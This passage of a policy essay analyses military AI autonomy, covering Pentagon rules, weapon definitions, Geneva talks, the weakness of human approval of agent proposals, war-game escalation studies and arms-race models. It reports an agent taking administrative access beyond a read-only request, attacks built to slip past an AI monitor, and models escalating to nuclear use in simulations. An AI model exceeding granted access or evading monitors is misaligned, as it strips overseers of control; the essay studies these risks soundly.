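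Newer evidence suggests that the department doesn't always follow its own AI principles, which the directive incorporates. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, surveyed officials on 10 of the Pentagon's more than 300 AI projects. KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) reports that four said their project's requirements did not match the principles, and three didn't know whether anyone would continuously monitor the system after deployment. The sample is small and some projects were at an early stage, but the directive makes monitoring a condition for fielding a weapon that needs senior review. The office that helps teach staff the principles had filled only three of its ten posts by February.

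### The argument that the software is the weapon

Kateryna Bondar and Matt Mande argue in CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* that an autonomous weapon can consist of software. CSIS is the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a research institute in Washington. Their argument runs as follows:

1. The directive defines an autonomous weapon system by what it does. Once activated, it can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator.
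2. Under a definition of this kind, it doesn't matter what the system is made of.
3. Orchestration software can combine sensor data, assign targets and decide when and what to strike. It will soon be able to do so without an operator.
4. Such software selects and engages targets, so it is an autonomous weapon system.

Bondar and Mande take much of their evidence from Ukraine, where drones carry out about 80% of strike missions on both sides. A single small-drone strike usually needs three to six people, so both armies have a strong reason to hand work to software. Ukraine's Delta system, which began in 2016 as a volunteer-made digital map, now combines data from drones, satellites and acoustic sensors and helps keep drones out of one another's way. But in the typical mission Bondar and Mande describe, people still decide what to attack. The third premise is partly a forecast, because Bondar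 and Mande expect orchestration software to take over the whole sequence only "eventually".

The argument also omits the first condition in the definition, which covers only "a weapon system" that can select and engage targets. The directive excludes other systems and relies on the department's dictionary to define the term. Someone could therefore accept the first three premises and still deny that a program without a warhead is a weapon.

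The dictionary has long defined a weapon system as one or more weapons together with the equipment, people and means of delivery they need. An orchestrator connected to armed drones fits well as part of such a system. It therefore makes more sense to treat the orchestrator and its drones as one autonomous weapon system. Both would then go through the senior review without a new definition.

If an orchestrator picks a target and a drone attacks it automatically, the drone considered alone may not count as autonomous, because it didn't select the target. But it isn't semi-autonomous either, because the directive defines an operator as a person, and no person selected the target. A program office that assessed only the drone could conclude that it needed no senior review, while a separate office treated the orchestrator as ordinary software.

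Bondar and Mande want the revised directive to close this gap by covering "any agent" that can select and engage targets without a human operator. They don't intend this to slow the military down, and they also want it to own an orchestration system that works with every manufacturer's drones and to start experimenting with autonomy in exercises now.

### Would a wide definition cover ordinary planning tools?

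Bondar and Mande add that their definition would cover any military agent "whose actions can lead to a kill or to destruction". That description is much broader than the definition itself. An agent that forecasts the weather for pilots or decides which unit gets ammunition first can contribute to a death without selecting a target.

If 1% of the half-million agents on GenAI.mil had some influence on strikes and each needed both senior reviews, the top officials would face 10,000 reviews. They would have to approve most of the agents without reading much, and the few dangerous systems would get less attention than they do now. Bondar and Mande could avoid this by keeping to their definition and dropping the broader explanation. But the definition alone leaves out tools that recommend targets, which can also cause a wrongful strike if a commander trusts a bad recommendation.

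Just Security takes a more cautious approach, keeping the directive's existing categories and clarifying the difficult cases. In one such case, a brigade sends a swarm of drones to attack a tank formation that a scout saw 20 minutes earlier, but the tanks have scattered to find cover by the time the drones arrive. If the drones search for each tank separately, it is unclear whether they are still attacking the target group that the operator selected. The revised directive could resolve this by limiting the search area and the time since a person last saw the targets.

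A weapon may also be able to do more than its users allow. Anduril, an American arms company, has marketed its Altius drones as having an operator on the loop, but its chief executive said in a 2023 interview that a person still made the final decision on whether to attack. If so, the armed forces were using a potentially autonomous weapon as a semi-autonomous one. The directive partly deals with this by requiring senior review of weapons intended to have both modes. But a capability that nobody intends to use may escape the review until a software update or a change of orders brings it into use.

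Just Security also proposes that the revised directive specify how to classify AI agents that plan and carry out several steps. Its proposal is easier to adopt than a new definition, and it wouldn't burden ordinary planning tools. But examples alone won't settle who is responsible for reviewing a combination of software and drones from different suppliers, so the directive should state this explicitly.

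### Three systems under the definitions

The table shows how the directive and the CSIS proposal apply to three systems. The drones in the second and third cases are assumed to carry explosives and obey the orchestrator automatically.

| System | Under the 2023 directive | Under the CSIS definition |
|---|---|---|
| A tool ranks possible targets, and a person approves each strike | Decision support, or part of a semi-autonomous weapon; no senior review | Not autonomous, although the broader explanation would cover it |
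| An orchestrator assigns drones to targets that a person has listed | Semi-autonomous, if the list names individual targets or specific groups | Not autonomous, unless the orchestrator can choose other targets |
| An orchestrator finds targets and sends drones to attack them | Autonomous, if officials treat the software and drones as one system; senior review unless exempt | Autonomous |

The directive allows a semi-autonomous weapon to point out possible targets, rank selected targets and decide when to fire, as long as an operator keeps control over which targets it attacks. The directive sets no minimum time for the operator's decision. Agent Network, as the department describes it, belongs in the first row.

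The second system is the hardest to classify because small changes can move it to the third row. A person has selected the targets if the list reads "the three launchers at this crossroads", but if it reads "any launcher in this valley", the person has named only a type of target and the software selects the targets. The software also selects targets if the orchestrator has permission to replace one it can't find. An inspector would therefore need to see the actual instructions and permissions as well as the product's description.

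For the third system, the result shouldn't depend on whether the department bought the orchestrator and the drones under one contract or two. This is the CSIS proposal's biggest improvement over the current text. But the third system could still avoid senior review if a person supervised it and it only defended a ship against incoming missiles, which seems right given how little time the crew would have to react.

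### The revision due in September

In June, President Trump's memorandum NSPM-11 gave the department 90 days, until 3 September, to update the directive, and ordered annual reviews after that. No new version had appeared by the end of September, according to Washington Post reporting relayed by RTVI's *«Смерть от тысячи порезов»*. No revised text could be found as of 4 December, so any changes are not publicly known, though the department may have finished a version without publishing it. Meanwhile, the department has approved the mission of the new Autonomous Warfare Command, according to the 30 November memo obtained by Vincent.

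The defence act for fiscal year 2024 requires the department to notify Congress's defence committees within 30 days of changing the directive, and the following year's act requires it to report periodically to Congress on the approval and deployment of lethal autonomous weapons.

A week after Trump signed the memorandum, Senator Ruben Gallego, an Arizona Democrat and former Marine, sent Hegseth six questions. Gallego (2026) asked how the new directive would prevent friendly fire, including deaths caused by targeting recommendations from decision-support systems. His question covers more than the current senior review, which wouldn't apply to the ranking tool in the table. He worried that an enemy could trick a hastily introduced weapon into killing civilians, and that the host country would then close its bases or airspace to American forces. He also asked whether the department briefs allies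 about autonomous weapons on their territory and has staff assigned to prevent civilian harm.

The *Responsible Artificial Intelligence Defense Act of 2026*, a bill from Democratic senators Chris Coons and Jack Reed, would put much of the policy into law. It would keep the directive's definition of an autonomous weapon but also require reviews of AI capabilities. An approval would last three years, and weapons exempt under the old process could need a new review. The bill would ban AI from deciding to launch a nuclear weapon. It would exempt cyber agents only if officials reasonably judged them non-lethal, so a tool like ECHOTRIBBLE might need approval.

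The bill is less clear about human judgment. It divides "appropriate levels of human judgment" into two levels, defined by how much harm a failure could do, but doesn't specify how much judgment each requires. The bill extends to targeting software, but it also exempts systems that are not weapon systems, which could undo that extension. A weapon that no human continuously monitors could also be exempt if the defense secretary found it safer than supervised alternatives and no congressional defense committee objected within 30 days.

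Section 917 of the Senate Armed Services Committee's draft defence act for fiscal year 2027 would authorise a Robotic and Autonomous Systems Command with its own budget and the authority to test its equipment under operational conditions. The command responsible for testing a weapon could then also be eager to field it. National Law Review's *Pentagon Seeks to Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt* reports that only the Senate's version of the act included the provision in October. It adds that the president may already be able to create such a command himself, although special powers over budgets and purchases may need legislation.

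### Weapons reviews and the law of armed conflict

International law applies however a country classifies its weapons. Article 36 of the first Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions, adopted in 1977, requires a state that develops or acquires a new "weapon, means or method of warfare" to determine whether international law would prohibit its use in some or all circumstances. "Means or method" is broader than "weapon", so the duty probably extends to software that plays a direct part in choosing what to attack.

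The United States has not joined the protocol, but Directive 3000.09 requires legal reviews of both autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons, including modifications. A weapon that is exempt from the senior officials' review can therefore still need a legal review. An orchestrator is harder to review than a missile because its behaviour depends on its model, its tools and the permissions of its subagents. A lawyer who approved it may know little about how it behaves after its model is replaced.

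The department is also trying to speed up legal reviews. A memorandum says reviews of weapons that shoot down or disable drones should generally take no more than 10 days once the lawyers have the necessary information, according to The St. Kitts Nevis Observer's *Department of War Accelerates Counter-UAS Employment to Defend American Airspace Sovereignty*. Different parts of the department must share completed reviews, which avoids repeating work on identical equipment. A 10-day deadline would be risky for an orchestrator, since that may be too short to gather test results on rare failures.

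A legal review before use doesn't settle whether a particular attack is lawful. Three rules apply each time:

| Rule | What it requires | A difficulty for an orchestrator |
|---|---|---|
| Distinction | Attack only fighters and military objects, never civilians or civilian objects | A farmer's lorry may look like a missile launcher from above |
| Proportionality | Don't attack if the expected civilian harm would be excessive compared with the military advantage | Software may count the people nearby, but the advantage depends on the commander's wider plan |
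| Precaution | Do everything feasible to check the target and reduce harm, and cancel the attack if the target proves to be wrong | A drone that has lost contact can't receive an order to cancel |

None of these rules expressly requires a person to approve every target. But the protocol's duties of precaution apply to "those who plan or decide upon an attack", which means people. A commander who sends out an orchestrator without knowing how it recognises a launcher may have broken the law before the orchestrator chooses a target. Limits on area and time help because the commander can check a small area for civilians beforehand, and the situation has less time to change.

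Commanders can also misjudge proportionality when software divides an attack into separate tasks. Suppose an orchestrator plans 200 strikes on ammunition trucks, each expected to kill 0.1 civilians. An officer who reviews one strike at a time may reasonably approve them all, although together they are expected to kill 20 civilians. Several countries judge the military advantage of an attack as a whole. Commanders who do this should also consider the total expected civilian harm before the orchestrator splits up the attack.

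### The 2026 talks in Geneva

Governments have discussed more specific rules for over a decade under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty with 128 parties. In a 2025 draft, the convention's expert group described a lethal autonomous weapon as a functionally integrated combination of weapons and technological components. That wording would cover an orchestrator together with its drones.

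The expert group's session ended on 4 September 2026 with a weaker text, which was only advisory. The Washington Post, as relayed by RTVI, reported that American and Russian diplomats spent about 15 hours removing requirements, including that autonomous weapons be predictable and reliable and that a person check targets chosen by AI before a strike. The account comes from three people familiar with the closed talks, and neither government commented. The Post noted that the deleted passages resembled the Pentagon's own directive, which requires reliable weapons and human judgment. However, requiring a human check of each target would have gone further than the directive.

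The convention's review conference followed on 16–20 November. Brazil, Austria and five other countries proposed negotiations on a binding treaty. About 100 countries supported binding rules, while the United States, Russia and Israel opposed the proposal, according to Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement*. Decisions need consensus, so a single country could have blocked the proposal.

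UN Secretary-General António Guterres had wanted a binding treaty by the end of 2026. The conference instead gave the expert group two years to develop an instrument and recommend whether it should be binding. The UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, called this a "significant achievement" (News, *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation despite lack of binding treaty*, 2026).

The International Committee of the Red Cross regretted the missed opportunity. It wants to ban autonomous weapons that are unpredictable or that directly target people, and to restrict the rest. In October, 163 states had backed a UN resolution calling for negotiations on an instrument. The new mandate creates no restrictions (NetNewsLedger, *UN-backed talks extend autonomous weapons discussions without binding rules*, 2026), so the existing law of armed conflict continues to apply.

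Countries that want binding rules sooner could negotiate a treaty outside the convention, as others did for anti-personnel mines and cluster munitions. They wouldn't need consensus, but the treaty would bind only the countries that joined, and neither the United States nor Russia has joined the mine or cluster munitions treaties.

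## Does a human who approves the decisions control the system?

Companies, agencies and armed forces promise that a person will approve what their agents propose, and the EU's AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk systems. A record of who approved each decision shows that someone clicked "approve", but not that they were in a position to refuse. A reviewer needs five things to control a system by approving its decisions, and an orchestrator makes each of them harder to provide.

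| What the reviewer needs | Why an orchestrator makes it harder |
|---|---|
| Enough time | Subagents work in parallel, so proposals can arrive faster than anyone can read them |
| Independent information | The reviewer often sees only a summary, which the orchestrator wrote from its subagents' summaries |
| The skill to judge | One job may combine law, accounting and programming, and few people know all three |
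| The power to refuse | A refusal holds up every task that depends on the result, and the reviewer has to justify the delay |
| A way to undo | Subagents may have sent emails or changed records before the proposal reached the reviewer |

Independent information is probably the hardest to provide, because reading the original documents takes a long time, as in the federal hiring example. Even a reviewer who has an hour for each proposal has little control if they see only the orchestrator's summary.

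### Thirty-six seconds for each proposal

Suppose a team of agents makes 400 proposals an hour and four people share the reviewing. Each person has to review 100 proposals an hour, which leaves 36 seconds for each one. That is long enough to read a short summary but not the file it is based on.

Suppose that 200 of 10,000 proposals (2%) are bad and reviewers catch 70% of them. They stop 140 and let 60 through. One possible improvement is to use a rule to pick out the risky proposals and send only those to reviewers. If the rule picks 1,000, reviewers have six minutes for each proposal instead of 36 seconds. All the figures in the table are assumptions.

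| Proposals that people review | Time for each | Share of the bad ones in front of them that they catch | Bad proposals that get through |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 10,000 | 36 seconds | 70% | 60 |
| 1,000, including 180 of the 200 bad ones | 6 minutes | 70% | 74 |
| 1,000, including 180 of the 200 bad ones | 6 minutes | 90% | 38 |
| 1,000, including 140 of the 200 bad ones | 6 minutes | 100% | 60 |

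Sending fewer proposals to review lets more bad ones through unless the extra time helps reviewers catch a larger share of those they see. If hurried reviewers who see every proposal catch 140 bad ones, and a rule sends 180 of the bad ones to review, the reviewers need to catch at least 78% of those to do as well. If the rule finds only 140, even perfect reviewers do no better than the hurried ones. The rule therefore matters as much as the reviewers, and someone has to test it on proposals it did not mark as risky.

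### Experiments on automation bias

People who trust automated advice more than it deserves show *automation bias*. The opposite mistake, rejecting a machine's good advice, is called *algorithm aversion*.

*Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) tested for both in 9,000 adults from nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. (Horowitz is the official who presented the Pentagon's 2023 directive on autonomous weapons to reporters.) Participants had seven or ten seconds to decide whether a partly hidden aircraft belonged to their own country or an enemy. In most rounds they then got a recommendation, supposedly from either an AI or a human analyst, and could change their answer. The recommendation was right or wrong at random. The researchers described some advisers as extensively tested and others as still in training.

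Participants who knew least about AI had an estimated 20% chance of changing their answer after AI advice, compared with 25% for those with a moderate background in AI and 16% for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn conclude that a little knowledge makes people overconfident in AI. But changing an answer is the right response to good advice, so this is only an indirect measure of bias. The figure for the most knowledgeable people is less certain, since only 25 participants answered both factual questions about AI correctly.

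Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) repeated the experiment in *What is Human in Judgment?* with 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, and compared them with 702 people from the earlier survey who were of similar age and had attended university. In the easier rounds, where participants could check the answer, the cadets switched to a wrong answer on the AI's advice in 3.9% of trials, against 9.0% for the comparison group. When only trials with wrong advice are counted, the adjusted estimates are 8.3% for the cadets and 18.2% for the comparison group. The cadets also switched nearly twice as often when the AI was well tested as when it was still in training.

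Military training may explain the difference, but the experiment can't prove it, because the cadets took the test in 2025 and the public took it in 2022, before most people had used a chatbot.

Kahn and colleagues also report that both groups rejected correct AI advice in about 45% of trials. This figure probably overstates algorithm aversion, because the analysis seems to include trials in which the AI agreed with the cadet, who had no reason to switch. The 236 cadets each had five easier rounds, and four of the nine test conditions included AI advice, so one would expect about 524 trials with AI advice, and the analysis contains 516.

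Trusting an automated system too much and trusting it too little have both contributed to deaths in military operations. In 2003, two accidents involving the Patriot missile system killed three people. Errors in the system's automated identification contributed to them, as did crews' habit of relying on its automatic settings. In 1988, the crew of the USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner. According to Kahn and colleagues, the ship's combat system had correctly identified the plane as civilian, but the crew rejected that information.

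The cadets could look at the aircraft themselves, an advantage that a reviewer of agents may lack. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), 36 people oversaw an agent that wrote code. They ran tests and inspected the results but never produced the evidence that would have exposed a silent defect, and they sometimes misread the evidence they had. Their confidence stayed about the same from task to task, although their success at finding defects varied greatly. A manager therefore can't identify weak reviews by asking reviewers how confident they are.

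*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) points out that users have to pursue their own goals while judging the safety and accuracy of the agent's steps. They are also more likely to agree with an AI system's decision if they see it before forming their own. An agency could have its reviewers write down a provisional decision before seeing the orchestrator's, but 36 seconds is too short for that.

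There is still little evidence from ordinary work. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) notes that most research on oversight uses artificial checking tasks or is largely conceptual. Real reviewers may know their subject better than the participants in these experiments, but they also face deadlines and must stay attentive for months.

### How programmers use the "approve" button

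The best data from daily use come from Claude Code, which until August asked most users to approve commands one at a time. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approved 97% of these requests. A quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks switched off, and 62% of users had at some point switched them off or clicked "don't ask again" for operating system commands.

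Most commands are harmless, so a high approval rate doesn't prove that users are careless. When Claude presented a plan instead of a single command, users rejected it 39% of the time. They may have rejected plans because they disliked them rather than because the plans were dangerous, but they were at least reading them.

To find out whether people notice danger, Anthropic had a research company recruit 1,053 paid testers for a coding study. Partway through each session, one approval request showed a clearly dangerous command. The testers refused it 13.6% of the time. The refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more requests. An AI monitor blocked 89% of the same commands.

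If reviewers in the earlier example caught 13.6% of the 200 bad proposals, 173 would get through. Only 22 would get through with a monitor that caught 89%.

Anthropic sells Claude Code and wants customers to let it work for longer, so it benefits from this result. The testers were working on an artificial project, and people protecting their own files might be more careful, but the gap is probably too large for that to explain all of it. Adding the testers as a second check would have raised the share of dangerous commands caught only from 89.0% to 89.6%, because they caught just 6 of the 116 that the monitor missed.

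On 14 August Anthropic began making the monitor the default for new sessions on most of its plans. It also found that, among real sessions its safety systems had flagged, serious harm the user hadn't explicitly asked for appeared in 6.3% of those with manual approval and 2.4% of those with the monitor. This is weaker evidence than the experiment, because users chose their own settings and an AI model graded the harm.

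People can let an agent run and still keep watch over it. Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic’s Claude Code* describes a study in which experienced users approved fewer steps but interrupted more often during complex tasks. Trust may not be the only reason they approved fewer steps. The Greek Courier's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), a repost of that study, includes Anthropic's caveat that some users may have been changing a default that never suited them.

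### The reports about Israel's targeting systems

The best-known claims about hasty approval concern Lavender, a system that the Israeli army used in Gaza after the Hamas attack of 7 October 2023. The journalist Yuval Abraham reported in April 2024 that it had marked tens of thousands of people as suspected militants. A source quoted in Longreads' *Lavender the AI machine directing Israel's bombing spree in Gaza* (2024) said that officers often served as a "rubber stamp" and that he would spend about 20 seconds on each target before authorising a bombing, to make sure that the person was male. Meyer (2024), in *Israel’s reported use of AI in its Gaza war may explain thousands*, adds that the list reportedly reached 37,000 people at one point, but notes that Abraham's sources were anonymous and that Fortune, Meyer's magazine, couldn't verify their accounts.

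A Washington Post investigation that December, republished by the NZ Herald, reported that vetting a recommended target took between three minutes and five hours. Two people said that the army had required two pieces of intelligence from human sources to confirm a Lavender prediction, but reduced this to one at the start of the war. One soldier said that some poorly trained troops attacked people without confirming the prediction. Senior commanders weren't told whether a recommendation came from an algorithm or a human source, so they couldn't know when to ask for more evidence.

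The Israel Defense Forces (IDF) rejects the central claims. In a statement updated in October 2026, the IDF (2024) describes Lavender as a database that helps analysts cross-reference existing intelligence. It says that a trained analyst must identify each target, an authorised intelligence officer must approve it, and an operational commander decides whether to strike. It also says that being in the database can't be the sole basis for treating someone as a target. In an earlier statement to the Guardian, the IDF also denied using AI to predict whether a person is a terrorist. This contradicts the Post's sources, who said that Lavender scored people by how likely they were to belong to a militant group.

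Some outside researchers also doubt the 20-second claim. Kahn and colleagues think the claim is probably wrong and that the use of Lavender reflected how much uncertainty commanders were willing to accept. *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza*, from the British defence institute RUSI, suggests that if the checks really were that short, automation bias, pressure to approve many targets and analysts' fatigue were all likely causes.

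Both accounts could be partly true, because the army's denial is mostly about what its rules require and the anonymous sources describe what some officers did. An outsider could establish how officers approved targets in practice only with the army's records, including how long officers spent on each target, what evidence they opened and how often they refused approval. Any armed force that says a human approves every strike could keep such records and show them to an inspector.

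### What simulated crises can show

In *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (2024), Rivera and colleagues had five AI models, including GPT-4 and Claude 2, play the governments of eight countries in invented international crises. All five escalated conflicts in ways that were hard to predict, and in rare cases they used nuclear weapons. Those models are now several generations old.

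In *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), Kenneth Payne of King's College London had three models released in 2025, GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash, play the leaders of rival nuclear powers in 21 games. At least one side used a tactical nuclear weapon in 95% of the games, though all-out nuclear attacks were rare. No model chose to give in or withdraw. GPT-5.2 was fairly restrained in open-ended games but much more aggressive in games with a deadline.

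The 95% is not an estimate of what would happen in a real crisis, because Payne's games offered nuclear weapons as ordinary moves and the models may have treated the crisis as fiction. The models also made the decisions themselves, so the games don't measure whether a general or a president would follow the same advice. The effect of the deadline is more useful, because it suggests how wording could influence a human's decision. If a staff officer adds "we must decide by noon" to a request, the model may recommend a different action, and the commander who approves it may never learn why. An armed force could test for this by running each request several times with small changes in wording. It could also test how its officers handle the same crisis with good advice, bad advice or none.

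### Alternatives to approving each action

| Form of control | How it can fail | When it beats approving each action |
|---|---|---|
| Limits set beforehand | The limits have a gap, or are so tight that staff switch them off | Staff can list the forbidden actions in advance, and software enforces the list |
| Reversible actions | Nobody notices the mistake in time, or secret information has already leaked | Mistakes come to light quickly and are cheap to undo |
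| Sampling and audit | Bad actions outside the sample go ahead | A single mistake does little damage, and managers need to know how common mistakes are |
| AI monitors | The monitor has the same blind spots as the agent, or the agent finds a way round it | People can't read all the actions, and the danger is visible in the action itself |
| Authority earned by record | The model or the work changes, so the old record no longer applies | The task stays much the same, and mistakes come to light |

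Software that limits what an AI system can do doesn't get tired, as a human approver does. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a closed environment for agents as safe but laborious, because someone has to configure each new capability. Such an environment is safe only if it has no gaps, and in September OpenAI found several in its own research environment.

A delay can make an action reversible. If the bank had held agents' large payments for 24 hours, the tenant in the earlier example might have got her $8,000 back, as long as someone noticed the mistake that day. This is harder with an orchestrator, because its other subagents may already have acted on the payment, and the bank would have to hold those actions too.

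An audit measures mistakes better than it prevents them. Reviewing 10,000 proposals for 36 seconds each takes 100 hours. In the same time, auditors could examine a random sample of 600 for ten minutes each. If 200 of the 10,000 were bad and the auditors caught every bad one in their sample, they would find about 12 and could estimate that between roughly 1% and 3.5% of all proposals were bad. The other 188 or so would go through.

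AI monitors are good at comparing an action with the instruction behind it. In one case at Anthropic, someone asked Claude to set up read-only access to billing records, but Claude chose a role with full administrative control, and the monitor blocked the action. Monitors do less well against deliberate attacks. Apollo Research wrote attacks to get past this monitor, which missed 12% of them before Anthropic improved it and 7% afterwards. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

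Army Cyber Command hopes to give its agents more freedom as their record improves, but it is hard to decide how good that record has to be. According to Ynetnews, the Israeli army approved extensive use of Lavender after checking a random sample and finding it 90% accurate. That might be good enough for sorting documents, but if it meant that one in ten people on a list of 37,000 was not a militant, the list would have contained about 3,700 wrong names. The IDF denies that it was a list of approved targets, but the same problem applies to any system given authority because of its average accuracy.

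Human approval works best for a small number of serious decisions that are hard to reduce to rules and that leave time to examine the evidence. The organisation with 100 hours of reviewing time could use a monitor to screen all 10,000 proposals. Its staff could then read the original documents for the 200 proposals that are hardest to undo, spending 20 minutes on each, and spend ten minutes on each of 200 others chosen at random. The orchestrator should not influence which proposals count as hard to undo, because it could otherwise keep its worst mistakes away from the reviewers.

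## Does competition between states force earlier deployment?

Officials who want fewer checks on military AI often argue that rivals won't wait. In January Hegseth called moving too slowly a bigger risk than imperfect alignment. When he announced the Autonomous Warfare Command in September, he said that "the pace of war is changing faster than the process to support it", according to The Straits Times' *Pentagon creates ‘Autowarcom’ to expand AI and drone capabilities*. The argument has four steps:

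1. Autonomy gives an armed force a military advantage.
2. Rivals are already fielding autonomous systems.
3. A country that waits is therefore in danger.
4. So it should loosen the controls that slow it down.

### What does autonomy add?

Most drones need a radio link to an operator, which jamming, hills or distance can cut. Software can fly the last part of the route without that link. Kateryna Bondar, co-author of the CSIS report on autonomous weapons discussed earlier, found in a March 2025 study of Ukraine that such software raised the share of drones hitting their targets from 10–20% to about 70–80%. At the midpoints of those ranges, an army needs about 1.3 drones per hit instead of nearly seven. But a person can still pick the target, with the software only steering the drone to it.

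An orchestrator that also picked targets could save much more labour, because each small-drone strike still needs several people and Ukraine uses hundreds of thousands of drones a month, according to CSIS. The advantage would be large if the software chose targets as well as people do, but no armed force has published evidence that it can. The first premise is therefore well supported for guidance software but mostly a forecast for agents that direct an attack.

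### Which systems are in use?

Ukraine's Delta system combines sensor data, identifies friend and foe, and provides secure messaging and live video that AI helps to analyse. It also takes in reports that civilians send through chatbots. Russian military theorists have named Delta as a Ukrainian advantage, and Russia is urgently building an equivalent called Svod. Competition clearly sped up adoption in this case, but Russia set out to copy a shared picture of the battlefield, which doesn't require letting software choose targets.

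| System | What it is for | What the public evidence supports |
|---|---|---|
| Delta (Ukraine) | Combining battlefield data and coordinating drones | In wide use |
| Glaz/Groza (Russia) | Similar work for drone units; civilians drove its development | In use |
| Svod (Russia) | An equivalent of Delta | Under construction |
| V2U (Russia) | Attack drone that can reportedly find its own targets | In use, but its degree of autonomy is uncertain |
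| "AI commander" (China) | Playing the senior commander in simulated wars | Laboratory research |
| Planning system from Xi'an (China) | Assessing battlefield scenarios | Its developers' claim |

Ukraine's military intelligence service said in June 2025 that Russia's V2U drone could search for and select targets using AI. Bondar and Mande write that nobody has fielded a drone that handles a whole mission alone, though Russia has come closest, but later they write that Russia is "already fielding fully autonomous systems". Perhaps the V2U can choose a target but can't plan the rest of its mission. Even if it is fully autonomous, it works alone rather than directing other agents.

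The evidence about China comes largely from research papers. The South China Morning Post reported in 2024 that researchers at a college of the National Defence University had built an "AI commander", confined to the laboratory, to run simulated operations involving all branches of the armed forces. In 2025 Reuters described a claim from Xi'an Technological University that a system using the Chinese model DeepSeek had assessed 10,000 battlefield scenarios in 48 seconds, compared with 48 hours for human planners. The humans would then have spent about 17 seconds on each scenario, so the scenarios must be far simpler than real plans.

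Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, says in VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* that China's armed forces want AI to help them decide faster than their adversaries. ("SI", for super intelligence, is the Trump administration's term for AI.) This is an aim, and no public evidence shows that China's commanders use teams of agents in operations, though China may have better systems that it keeps secret.

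Governments have overestimated rivals before. In the late 1950s many American politicians and officials believed that the Soviet Union was ahead in long-range missiles, until satellite photographs showed in 1961 that it had only a few. Satellites can't photograph software, so a similar mistake about a rival's AI agents could last longer.

### A race between two teams

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) uses game theory to study how competition affects safety. In its model, several teams race to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability c, drawn at random between 0 and μ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). A team's score is c − s, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

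A working AI is worth 1 to the team that built it and 1 − e to any other team, where e is the *enmity* between the teams. A disaster is worth 0 to everyone. The teams don't care who wins if e = 0, while a rival's success is as bad as a disaster if e = 1.

Suppose there are two teams, each knows the other's capability, and the leader is ahead by Δ. If the leader chooses safety s, its rival can overtake only by choosing a level below s − Δ, so the rival's expected value from winning is less than s − Δ. Letting the leader win is worth s(1 − e) to the rival. Overtaking can therefore pay only if

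s − Δ > s(1 − e), which means s > Δ/e.

The leader chooses the highest safety level at which no other team would gain by overtaking it. This level is the lead divided by the enmity (Δ/e), up to a maximum of 1. If each team knows only its own capability (c), the leader can't adjust its safety level to the size of its lead. With two teams, it then chooses c/(1 + e), also capped at 1. The table applies both formulas to a leader with a capability of 0.8.

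| Enmity | Rival's capability | Lead | Leader's safety if both capabilities are known | Leader's safety if each team knows only its own |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.7 | 0.1 | 0.10 | 0.40 |
| 1 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.40 |
| 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.1 | 0.20 | 0.53 |
| 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 1.00 | 0.53 |

The leader takes more risk when it knows a rival is close, and can be careful when it knows the rival is far behind. Lower enmity makes the leader safer in every row.

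Armstrong and colleagues stress that information usually increases the danger, but they found an exception when enmity (e) is low and capability matters little compared with risk-taking (low μ). With μ = 1 and e = 0.5, the average chance of disaster is about 56% if teams know only their own capability and 42% if they know both teams' capabilities. With μ = 2 and e = 1, the chances are 33% and 42%, so the extra information increases the danger. These percentages follow from the model's assumptions and are not forecasts.

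Some of those assumptions fail for military adoption. The model's race ends with the first AI, but armed forces introduce many systems over the years and can copy a rival's good ideas. An army that is six months behind may have time to catch up, unless war breaks out first. In the model, precautions only slow a team down, but testing a real weapon also shows whether it hits the right target. A disaster in the model hurts all teams equally, whereas a faulty military agent may hurt only its owner's troops, or only foreign civilians.

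Governments also lack the exact knowledge of a rival's capability that teams have in the public version of the model, and have to rely on boasts, leaks and intelligence reports. If the leader in the table's second row wrongly believed that its lead was 0.1 instead of 0.5, it would cut its safety level from 0.50 to 0.10. Officials who exaggerate a rival's progress can therefore create some of the danger they are warning about.

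### Buying software and learning to use it

Two theories suggest that a short delay in fielding a system often matters less than the race argument implies. In *The Diffusion of Military Power* (2010), Michael Horowitz argued that the spread of a military innovation depends on how much it costs and how much an organisation must change to use it. He called this *adoption-capacity theory*. Aircraft carriers, for example, were expensive and required navies to reorganise around aircraft, so few countries used them well.

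Commercial agents are cheap by military standards, but to use them, an armed force has to share data across its branches, retrain its staff and decide what the agents may do. CSIS finds that the American services are each building their own command software on top of Maven or alongside it. Some Army units told its researchers they still struggled with poorly suited software on their Android devices. Loosening safety controls would do little to solve either problem.

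In *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024), Jeffrey Ding argues that a country's economy gains more from spreading a general-purpose technology widely than from inventing it first, and that spreading it takes many people with ordinary engineering skills. Germany led the chemical industry in the late nineteenth century, but the United States spread machine-based production more widely and became the stronger industrial power. On this view, a country with slightly worse agents but many people who can connect, test and repair them could do better than the country with the best model.

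Supporters of a race can also use both theories. If organisations learn slowly, they should start early, and Bondar and Mande point out that Russia learns from every engagement in Ukraine. Ding's examples also took decades, while a war may last weeks. This is a good argument for experimenting now, but the exercises that Bondar and Mande recommend don't require an army to drop its controls on real strikes.

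### Who gets hurt when a system fails?

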